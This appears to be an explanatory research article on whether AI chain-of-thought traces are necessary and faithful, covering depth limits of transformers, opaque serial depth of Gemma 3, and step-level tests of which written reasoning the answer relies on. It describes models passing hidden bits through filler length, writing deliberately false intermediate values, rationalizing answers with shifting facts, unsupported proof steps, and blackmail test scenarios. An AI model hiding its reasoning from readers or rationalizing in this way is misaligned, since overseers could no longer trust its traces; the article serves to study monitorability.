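A model that writes down the arrangement of the cups after each of n instructions needs about n tokens, and can handle a list of any length. The task is less sequential than it looks, because two neighbouring instructions combine into a single rearrangement. With 64 instructions, a circuit can combine 32 pairs at once, then 16 pairs of the results, and finish in six rounds. With 128 instructions it needs seven. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve this way, with depth growing as the logarithm of the input length. A transformer has a fixed number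 of layers, so without writing it fails on long enough lists if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, proofs of the positive results typically have the transformer simulate a machine step by step, using the generated tokens to keep track of the machine's state and the contents of its tape. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows similarly that T written tokens are enough for any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. Neither kind of proof requires the text to look like an argument, and a log of machine states is enough.

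### Are the assumptions still unproved?

The separation of constant-depth from logarithmic-depth circuits (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹) apparently remains unproven. In January 2026, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) described it as widely believed but unproven. Since then AI has produced major proofs in complexity theory, including one that Anthropic released in November of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials require. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, although theorists had long seen the result as a big step towards separating other classes. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), from the same month, still says that transformers of fixed depth cannot track five shuffled objects at every length "unless TC⁰ = NC¹".

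One limit can be proved without relying on a conjecture. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* shows that, without writing out intermediate steps, a transformer that stores each number in a constant number of bits can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class of problems that TC⁰ circuits can solve without majority gates. Theorists have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, so such a transformer cannot always tell whether most of the digits in a long enough string are 1s.

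The conjecture matters less in practice than it might seem. If TC⁰ = NC¹, shallow circuits for the cups exist, but training might never find one. Trained models already fall short of what theory allows. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), transformers learned to add binary numbers only when the inputs were small, although even AC⁰ circuits can add. Small transformers could not learn to check whether a given link was present in a network. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, transformers with two and six layers tracked five objects correctly on at most 14.4% of sequences of length 40, a length within their training range. So a model may have to write much more than the theorems require.

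### What dots can and cannot replace

The theorems above concern what some transformer could do. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on any particular transformer, whatever its training. A task's ceiling is the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach on it. If the model's trace is replaced with text that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, such as a row of dots or the question again, the model's accuracy can't exceed that ceiling. This is because producing the replacement text takes only shallow computation and producing the answer takes one more pass, so the two together still make a shallow circuit.

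They tested this on a version of the cups task that uses 60 of the 120 rearrangements, so guessing is right one time in 60. Small transformers that learned to write the running result solved lists of every length tried, from 8 to 128, and dropped to chance when the researchers erased the trace. Transformers that learned to answer directly did well only up to a certain length, which increased with more layers. He and his colleagues put the ceiling for this task at chance. That must also depend on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, since otherwise a shallow circuit could combine all the instructions and the ceiling would be 100%.

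Yet meaningless tokens sometimes help. He and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Pfau and colleagues and by Goyal and colleagues, in which filler or pause tokens reproduced some of the gains from a chain of thought. This is compatible with the theorem, because a task can require many computations without requiring a long sequence of them. Suppose a model has to say whether any three numbers in a list of 100 add up to 500. There are 161,700 sets of three, but each takes only two additions and a comparison, and no check depends on the result of another. Each filler token adds a column in which the model can run more checks, and the final column can collect the results.

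The dots don't add serial depth. The next token is a dot whatever the model has found at the top of one column, so nothing about the finding gets back to the bottom. The longest chain of dependent steps still runs through 60 layers, however many dots there are. This assumes that the model doesn't choose the number of dots. If it can stop after any number up to 1,024, it can pass itself ten bits of information by choosing when to stop, and a reader would see only a row of dots.

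He and colleagues' results show where the benefit ends. On lists of 32 rearrangements, models trained with reinforcement learning fell to chance accuracy under each of the three replacements the researchers tried. The researchers also erased the traces of open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the ceiling for these problems, so the drop doesn't prove that the problems are too deep for one pass. A trace often states the answer before it ends, so erasing the trace also removes the answer. When the researchers kept only the beginning of a trace, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer.

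### Opaque serial depth

None of this gives a number for a real model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines one, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do between two readable points. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens of the prompt and every token the model writes.

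To make "length" exact, they treat the whole computation as a circuit with two kinds of gate. One kind combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number, and the function may be made of several smooth pieces. For each readable point u, let f_u be the function that computes u from the readable points before it. Then

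depth(f_u) = the smallest possible longest path, over all circuits that compute f_u,

opaque serial depth = the largest depth(f_u), over all readable points u.

Because the measure uses the shallowest circuit, it doesn't depend on how an engineer wrote the code or on what counts as a layer. The circuits must also be of reasonable size (polynomial in the number of parameters), because otherwise an enormous lookup table could replace a long computation.

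Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its depth from the network as it stands. Their algorithm works backwards from a readable point and stops whenever it reaches another one. The depth at each operation is the operation's own depth plus the largest depth among its inputs. Adding n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs.

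Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Units in the first hidden layer have only one input, so they skip the addition.

| Stage | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
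| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

The network's depth is therefore at most 9. If each hidden layer had 4,096 units instead of four, the two sums would each take 12 steps instead of 2, and the bound would be 29. Widening the layers about a thousandfold adds only 20 steps, as many as adding five more hidden layers of four units.

The same calculation, done by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, gives these upper bounds, where T is the number of tokens in the sequence.

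| Model | Formula | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. For the largest model, increasing the sequence length from one token to the maximum of 131,072 adds only 340 steps, or 3%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates the bounds in seconds. It misses some simplifications, so its bounds are about 28% higher (5,728 for the smallest model).

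For transformers in general, the depth is O(L(log T + log D)), which means it grows no faster than L(log T + log D), up to a constant factor. L is the number of layers, T is again the number of tokens, and D is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token internally. The log T comes from attention, which sums over all the tokens, and the log D comes from sums over the numbers within one token's representation.

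A recurrent network also passes a hidden state from each token to the next. A computation can therefore move up through the layers and along through the tokens without becoming text, so the depth is O((L + T) log D). With L = 60 layers, T = 131,072 tokens and D = 4,096, and ignoring constants, the transformer's expression gives 60 × (17 + 12) = 1,740, while the recurrent network's gives about 1.57 million. The argument that long work must go through the text is therefore much weaker for a recurrent network.

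### What counts as readable

All of these numbers depend on which points someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user, but suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, or looking at what training rewarded the text for.

Sheffield and colleagues, whose work comes from the safety research group Redwood Research, turn the second suggestion into a rule. A written token counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

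- The model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating material that people can understand, which includes code and images as well as prose.
- Developers have not since added outputs with no meaning from that stage, such as an invented vocabulary or blends of several tokens. Markers with a meaning people have assigned, like one for the end of a text, are allowed.
- Developers have not altered the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data, such as an encoding of its activations.

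The main advantage of this rule is that anyone who knows a model's design and training plan can apply it before training starts. But the rule counts any text that derives from human writing as readable, including a garbled trace and the trace of a second model that learns by copying the garbled one. A model can therefore have a low depth by this measure even if its trace is useless.

Sheffield and colleagues also change the gates, allowing any function from two 32-bit values to one, and limit a circuit to 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

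L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. The 60-layer example comes to 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. They found no open-weight reasoning model above 17,000. The figure for one forward pass at full length covers the entire session, even if the model saves written notes or exchanges messages with other models, since every message is text.

Depth can also be a misleading measure of how much thinking a model can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unusually deep for its number of layers, but only because its design includes long runs of very small calculations. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition of depth.

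### Sixty-four boxes

The argument can require little text, as an invented example shows. A prompt lists a thousand numbered boxes in scrambled order. Each relevant box contains a slip with the number of another box higher up the list. The model starts at a given box and must give the number of the box it reaches after following 64 slips.

Suppose a model can follow 8 links of a chain without writing anything down. To follow a chain of 64 links, it must write down at least 7 intermediate results, which divide the chain into 8 stretches of 8 links. In general, if a model can follow k links without writing, the minimum number of written results for a chain of n links is n/k, rounded up, minus 1.

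| Links the model can follow without writing | Intermediate results it must write | Lines that may be decorative, if it writes all 63 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 56 |
| 16 | 3 | 60 |
| 32 | 1 | 62 |
| 64 | 0 | 63 |

The trace could look the same in all four rows. A careful model might list every box, so a reader would see 63 sensible steps whether the answer needed 7 of them or none.

There is no single set of 7 lines that the model needs, either. If the trace lists all 63 boxes, the model can still get the answer when any one line is deleted, or even seven in a row, but not eight. It needs enough results, close enough together, and many different selections of lines would provide that.

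The results also do not have to be in a form that people would recognise. As with the swapped words "safe" and "stolen", the model could add one to every box number it writes and subtract one when it reads the number back. The final answer would still be correct even though every line was false.

The number of links a model can follow may also rise faster than its depth. In the first round, the model can look up, for every box at once, the slip in the box it points to, which shows where two links lead. In the next round, it can combine these results to find where four links lead. Three rounds cover 8 links, five cover 32 and six cover all 64. A model that learned to do this could cut the required results from 7 to 1 with only two more rounds. Some tasks seem to have no such shortcut. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* gives repeated squaring as an example of a task that is hard to do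 in parallel. On such a task, the number of steps a model can manage should grow only in proportion to its depth.

Real models may need to write more than the minimum. When He and colleagues trained small transformers to write traces of various lengths for the rearrangement task, only those that wrote a result for every instruction solved it. But a test that forces an immediate answer can underestimate how far a model can get without writing, because the 56 spare lines in a trace give it extra columns to work in, just as dots do. Researchers should therefore measure k with filler in place of the trace.

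### How much a bound of 11,662 rules out

Gemma 3 27B cannot do a task in one pass if the task needs more than 11,662 operations in sequence. This bound is weaker than it sounds, because an operation here is a single addition or multiplication, and one step of written reasoning may take hundreds of them or more. No formula converts depth into a number of reasoning steps. The model may also use its depth badly and need to write on tasks that require far fewer sequential operations than the bound. In that case the need comes from that model's abilities, and another model with the same layout might not have it.

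Proving that a task needs that much depth is also hard. To prove that forecasting the vault's footage takes more than 11,662 operations in a row, we would have to rule out every shallower circuit of reasonable size. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for proving that a particular thought must appear in a trace. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do point to one encouraging case, the general problem of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve it, so a model with limited depth should struggle to plan a long and intricate theft without writing part of the plan down.

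Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that one point in a circuit shows part of the state of a computation and doesn't explain the method behind it. The same is true of a result that the model has to write down. A reader who sees "Box 412" can tell where the model has got to, but not whether it followed eight slips or guessed.

The argument doesn't apply to anything a model can work out in one pass. That includes easy questions, like the atomic number of gold, and short inferences inside hard problems. The predictor might need pages of notes to work out how a robber gets past the sensors and sets up the screen. Once those notes are in its input, it may need only another step or two to work out whether the diamond is gone, and it can take those steps without writing anything.

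## Which written steps the answer depends on

Because a model can do only so much in one pass, some results must appear in its trace, but we can't tell from this limit which lines the model used on a particular question. To find those lines, researchers change the trace and check whether the answer changes. Early tests measured the effect of the trace as a whole, and later ones score individual sentences.

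### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Much of this work builds on tests of a 175-billion-parameter chat model by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. The traces were short, averaging four sentences.

One test cuts the trace off after each sentence and makes the model answer at once. If the model already gives its eventual answer after the first of four sentences, the other three didn't change it. Another test inserts a mistake into one sentence and has the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the share of the population with at least four is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the trace had 20% in place of 24%, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the answer choices, and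 chose 4.67%.

Cutting a trace short tests whether its later sentences still matter, and inserting a mistake tests whether the model follows the text even when it is wrong. Neither test can rule out that the exact wording carries hidden information, so a second model reworded the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, and the first model continued from the new version. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly every task. A row of dots in place of the trace did not improve accuracy, so this model's benefit from the trace did not come from the extra tokens alone.

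The table covers five of the tasks. The last two columns give the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
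| MMLU (broad exam) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On ARC Easy, the model wrote nearly all of its trace after it could already give its answer. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so it must have turned right answers into wrong ones about as often as the reverse.

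Reliance on the trace also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than one with 175 billion did. Lanham and colleagues then tested addition problems, varying the difficulty by changing how many numbers to add. The models relied on the trace less when the sums were easier, and larger models relied on it less than smaller ones on the same sums. This fits the theory of forced content, since a larger model can do more without writing.

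These were ordinary chat models from 2023. A reasoning model's trace can be hundreds of times longer and state the same result in several places, so cutting it short gives little evidence about whether the answer depends on any one sentence in the middle.

### Scoring a single step

The restatement example above used the True Thinking Score of Zhao and colleagues, which gives each sentence its own number. Let y be the answer the model gives after its full trace. For a step s with preceding steps C, let p(C, s) be the probability of y when the model answers immediately after s. Write s′ and C′ for the altered versions. Then

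effect in the intact context = p(C, s) − p(C, s′)

effect in the altered context = p(C′, s) − p(C′, s′)

score = half the sum of the two effects, ignoring their signs.

The signs don't matter because a model that follows a harmful step is still using it. To alter a step, the researchers raise or lower its numbers by 1, 2 or 3. If it has no numbers, they delete it.

In one invented case, a model works out 15% of 240 by adding 24 and 12 to get 36, then checks that 240 × 0.15 = 36. The step under test is the check. In a second invented case, the question is how many sides a hexagon has, and the step under test is the statement that honeycomb cells are hexagons with 6 walls.

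| | Probability with the step | With the step altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage check, intact context | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Percentage check, altered context | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Honeycomb, intact context | 0.970 | 0.968 | 0.002 |
| Honeycomb, altered context | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

The percentage check scores (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4, and the honeycomb step scores (0.002 + 0.004)/2 = 0.003. The check is redundant but usable, because the answer doesn't depend on it when the earlier working is right but does when the earlier working is wrong. The honeycomb step is decorative, because it has almost no effect on the answer in either case. A test that used only the intact context would have scored both steps at about zero.

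Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of the remaining steps have little effect. When a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 worked on harder competition problems, its steps averaged about 0.03, with only 6.4% scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. High-scoring and low-scoring steps alternate within the same trace, so a reader can't skip to the part that matters.

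Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. This may not contradict Lanham and colleagues, who asked whether the answer needs any trace at all, while the score measures the share of sentences that have an effect. The newer comparison also covers models from different developers, and some may write more than others. Kimi-K2.6 had more decorative steps than Nemotron, even though it has about a trillion parameters and Nemotron has 120 billion.

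Most of the decorative steps are intermediate calculations, but some are self-checks. In one trace, a model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then reworked the algebra to check the result. Corrupting the numbers in that check changed the answer's probability by less than one part in a hundred billion in both contexts. In another trace, the model calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait", and recomputed it with more decimal places of √2. Every step of that check scored below 0.005. Both passages look like the model guarding against mistakes, and this kind of text reassures readers most.

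### Deleting steps and steering the model towards them

To test whether the score is useful, Zhao and colleagues deleted steps from finished traces and asked for an answer from what was left. Deleting the lowest-scoring half largely preserved accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. This is good evidence that the score identifies the steps needed to read the answer off a finished trace. It is weaker evidence that the model could have reached the answer without writing the low-scoring steps, because later lines already contained their results.

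Retraining is a stricter test because the model has to produce the shorter trace itself. After fine-tuning on 300 traces with half their steps removed, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. On easier school problems, its token use fell from 349 to 279 and its accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. The paper's abstract describes a 66% reduction, but that is roughly the share of tokens that remained on MATH. The model could therefore do without about a third of its usual text on MATH, which is less than the deletions suggest.

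The researchers also looked inside the models for a sign that a step was being used. They averaged the activations at steps scoring at least 0.9 and subtracted the average at steps scoring zero, which gave them a direction they could add to a step's activations. They first tested it on cases where a model had ignored an altered step and answered correctly. Adding the direction led a small Qwen model to a wrong answer in 55% of these cases, compared with 4% for a random direction of the same size. The direction evidently made the model use text it would otherwise have ignored.

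The reverse test is less convincing. Where an altered step had misled the Qwen model, subtracting the direction restored the right answer in 56% of cases, but subtracting a random direction did so in 27%. For a Llama model on MATH, the figures were 54% and 48%. Much of this effect may come from simply disturbing the misleading step. All of these figures are for the layer where steering worked best.

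Zhao and colleagues also took cases where a model had ignored a correct self-check after its earlier steps were altered, and steered the model towards that check. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases. A decorative check can therefore contain information that the model could use but doesn't.

### Early steps and hard questions

The score can miss the importance of early steps, because the model has to answer straight after the step under test. In the prompt with a thousand boxes, a model that can follow 8 links without writing still has 59 links to go after the fifth of its 63 lines. It can only guess the final box, whether the fifth line is right or wrong, so both effects are close to zero and the line counts as decorative. But if the model continued from a wrong fifth line, it would follow a different chain and finish at the wrong box. Zhao and colleagues found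 that later steps tend to score higher, and this may be part of the reason.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, take a trace that led to a right answer, alter one step, delete everything after it and have the model write the rest. With this method, early steps matter more, because an early error can affect more later steps. The final answer was wrong in 33.5% of cases when the altered step came a quarter of the way through, 27.4% at halfway and 22.5% at three quarters.

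Difficulty had a much larger effect than position. The table shows how often an altered step led to a wrong answer on GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Jia and Mu altered numbers on GSM8K and arguments on the other two, which makes the columns hard to compare. So they also altered numbers in a harder arithmetic task, and Gemma's rate rose from 3.9% to 64.5%. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts. Human reviewers found that the automatic scoring had exaggerated the problem on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, they put Gemma's rates for the three sets at 0%,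 15% and 24%, in the same order as before but with smaller gaps.

The DeepSeek model is the exception. It followed errors much less often, and its rate was lower on MMLU than on GSM8K. However, the researchers kept only its longer MMLU traces, which may have selected unusual questions. They suggest that reinforcement learning taught it to check its work, so its low rates might mean that it catches errors rather than ignores its trace.

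Jia and Mu also tried to steer Gemma between following an error and ignoring it, with far less success than Zhao and colleagues. Adding a single direction during generation had no clear effect, and their strongest combination of eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where the model had followed the error.

### Answers settled before the trace ends

It is also possible to leave the trace alone and look for the point at which the model has its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues compare three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace:

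- A probe, which is a small classifier, reads the model's activations over all the text so far.
- The researchers stop the model and make it answer.
- A second model reads the text and reports which option, if any, the first model has settled on.

If the probe and the forced answer predict the final answer well while the reader is still unsure of it, the model has information about its answer that it hasn't written down.

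On MMLU's recall questions, this gap was wide from the start. When DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% probability to the model's eventual answer before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times.

Boppana and colleagues compare how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise over the trace. For R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU but by only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions. On the hard questions, the answer became readable from the activations at about the same rate as it appeared in the text. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS 120B, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a wider survey of nine models on seven benchmarks, found that internal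 commitment to an answer coincided with the answer's arrival in the text on 61.9% of steps.

The link between backtracking and shifts in belief is more reassuring, though the detailed counts support it less strongly than the paper's abstract suggests. Backtracking, realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in R1's MMLU responses when the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, and 4.5% in the other responses. These steps also did not reliably coincide with the shifts. On MMLU, R1 tended to write that it was reconsidering after the probe had registered a shift, while GPT-OSS tended to write it before, and the pattern depended on the researchers' choice of thresholds.

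An early belief can also be wrong, and later steps can overturn it. In one example, R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's confidence in option B, which would have been right in Python 2, rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At the 38th step, R1 compared the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. Someone who stopped R1 at 90% would have got the wrong answer and mistaken the remaining steps for theatre.

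Such reversals seem uncommon on MMLU, where stopping R1 at 95% confidence kept 97% of the original accuracy. But a check can be real even when it changes nothing. A pilot who completes a checklist and finds no fault has still checked the aircraft, because a fault would have stopped the flight. To test whether a model's later steps are checks of this kind, researchers have to introduce something that a real check would catch. Unlike a probe on an undisturbed trace, the True Thinking Score does this by altering the context.

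### Facts that change with the question

The model sometimes seems to lean towards an answer before it writes anything. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, using pairs of reversed questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They made 4,834 pairs about dates, places, lengths and areas, and collected ten responses to each question. The prompts contained no hints, and nobody edited the traces.

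A pair of questions counts as rationalization if it meets three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that type of question lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. And it does worse on the question whose right answer goes against that lean.

| Model | Pairs with rationalization |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
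| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking up to 64,000 tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
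| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

All of these models are more than a year old, and the better ones had very low rates. Thinking for longer did not always help. With the larger thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped declining questions it lacked the information to answer, and sometimes made up facts instead.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked two versions of a question about which of two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*, came out later. It chose *Taal* in 25 of 25 responses to one version and *Puratchikkaaran* in 23 of 25 responses to the other. It always correctly dated *Taal* to 1999, but dated *Puratchikkaaran* before or after that depending on the version. When the researchers asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model said it didn't know when answering without thinking, and gave years from 1987 to 2013 when answering with thinking.

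It's hard to be sure that the answer came first. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that a question's wording might affect which facts the model recalls, and that these facts might then produce the answer. Two results suggest that this isn't the full explanation. In a median of 18% of the rationalized pairs, the model used the same facts both times and changed only its argument. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe used activations from the prompt alone to predict about two thirds of the variation in how far the model's answers leaned towards yes across different types of question.

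The lowest rates are harder to interpret because a human check found that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, and nine of the sixteen rates in the table are below that. An ambiguous pair can count as rationalization, though it doesn't always. For example, one of Claude's flagged pairs required comparing the areas of two cities, and sources give the area of one of them, Mérida, as either 27 or 59 square kilometres.

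Arcuschin and colleagues found that models' proofs sometimes claim reasoning that the written steps don't contain. In one competition problem, the task is to find the exponents n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of values for n = 2 that failed, and claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. The answer was right, but the trace contained no such examination. When the researchers showed the model that step in a new conversation, it called the deduction invalid. Such shortcuts were less common in models trained to reason at length.

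### Redundancy and repair

If editing a step has little effect on the answer, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have found the same information elsewhere, it may have corrected the edit, or it may never have used the step, and only in that last case is the step decorative.

Redundancy alone can make almost every step look unnecessary. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes deleting, rewording or otherwise changing one step at a time while keeping the rest of the trace. The answer stayed the same in the vast majority of cases, which the paper attributes to redundancy. In the box example, too, the model needs its trace, but removing any one line doesn't change its answer.

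Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, report what looks like a real case. On GSM8K, Kimi-K2.5 was right 2% of the time when it had to answer directly and 96% of the time with a trace, yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. They conclude that the trace helps but that its steps are interchangeable. That conclusion may be premature, because the model recovered the answer 91% of the time from a single sentence alone, and almost any one sentence of a solution seems unlikely to contain what the model was missing. Perhaps the direct prompt prevented the model from doing something it could otherwise do, although they tried three versions of that prompt and accuracy stayed near zero.

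The altered context in the True Thinking Score deals with some, but not all, of this redundancy. It changes only the numbers in the steps before the one being tested. The question stays intact, so a model that can work out the result again from the question doesn't need the step in either context.

Repair is easier to see when the model can keep writing. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B adding pairs of three-digit numbers. To add 435 to 111, the model writes that 111 + 400 = 511, that 511 + 30 = 541 and that 541 + 5 = 546. They changed one number, such as the second 511 to 611, and checked whether the next result became 641. Averaged over five kinds of step, the model followed the change 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the finished total, it followed the change only about half the time. Kang and colleagues infer that in the other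 half it had already determined the answer independently of the trace. It could instead have redone the last addition from numbers still in the text.

They then let the model continue after the edit and classified a sample of 60 traces by hand.

| What the model did | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Gave the right answer without acknowledging that it had dropped the faulty working | 13.3% |
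| Added a step that made the error part of a valid route | 10.0% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |

In one trace of the third kind, the edit made the model add 500 instead of 100 to 252. The model then subtracted 325 and got the correct total, 427. It must have had some information about the right total, because nothing else explains why it subtracted 325. The large first group is more ambiguous. A model that writes "Wait" and corrects a sum may be relying on its trace closely enough to check it, or it may already have the answer and be removing a conflict with it. In a test of only the final answer, both cases would count as evidence that the step didn't matter.

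Automatic classification makes this worse. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the continuations that avoided the error into those that ignored it and those that corrected it. The share it classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on which of four prompts it was given. Two human reviewers using a fixed definition agreed with each other on 97% of cases.

An edit can also change how much a model reasons without changing its answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that inserting random text or characters often made the reasoning more than 50% longer, even though models usually recovered. Rewording the trace shortened the reasoning by about 60% for most models. The paper links this shortening to a loss of expressed doubt, which led models to stop too early and made them less robust. Rewording is therefore a less neutral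 control than it seemed in Lanham and colleagues' short traces.

### When the model reacts to the test

Kang and colleagues make a stronger objection, that an edit can change how the model uses the step being tested. Their evidence comes from attention, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. They recorded the attention patterns on 20 unedited sums, then imposed those patterns on edited sums, which was possible because every trace had the same layout. For the second addition in the trace, the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time with these patterns imposed, compared with 21.1% when its attention was not fixed. Patterns taken from other edited sums gave 14.7%, so imposing a pattern does not by itself explain the rise.

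The most natural reading is that the model usually uses the number in its trace, but relies on it less when it looks wrong. If so, tests that use ordinary edits would underestimate how much the model relies on its own correct steps. If this happens widely, the model uses some of the steps that score near zero when its trace is left unedited.

The higher figure may be too high, though, because fixing attention also limits the model's ability to look back at the question. This may force the model to depend on a number that it would normally combine with other information. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that interventions can produce errors in both directions. Other parts of a network may compensate for a disrupted one and make it look unimportant, or an edit may activate a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Their main evidence comes from one fairly small model doing sums it may be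 able to do without writing out the steps. They suspect the same thing happens on harder tasks, since each step is still easy, but they have not tested this.

Researchers can avoid unnatural text by using only what the model writes itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) stop a trace partway through, have the model continue it many times, and compare the outcomes of different continuations. The method needs many samples and can't test a step the model almost never writes. In decision-making tasks, Macar and colleagues found that outside edits to the trace had small and unstable effects compared with choosing among the model's own continuations.

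In test scenarios where a model may resort to blackmail, some of its reasoning traces include sentences about preserving itself, which read like a motive. Resampling showed that these sentences had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail anyone.

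## Steps that are used but do not show why they were written

A sentence can be true, and the answer can depend on it, even if a reader can't tell why the model wrote that sentence instead of another. This case is the reverse of those self-preservation sentences, and it is harder to detect.

### The ELK question at every sentence

Each sentence of a trace is itself an output. Before the model writes its fifth sentence, it processes the question and the first four, and that internal computation determines what is likely to come next:

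question and earlier sentences → internal computation → next sentence → later sentences → answer

Each sentence in a chain of thought comes from the model's internal computation, just as the report in ELK comes from the predictor's internal state. The computation may contain much that the sentence leaves out, and people see only the sentence. Each sentence therefore raises the ELK question of whether it reflects what the model worked out or is just what a person would find sensible at that point.

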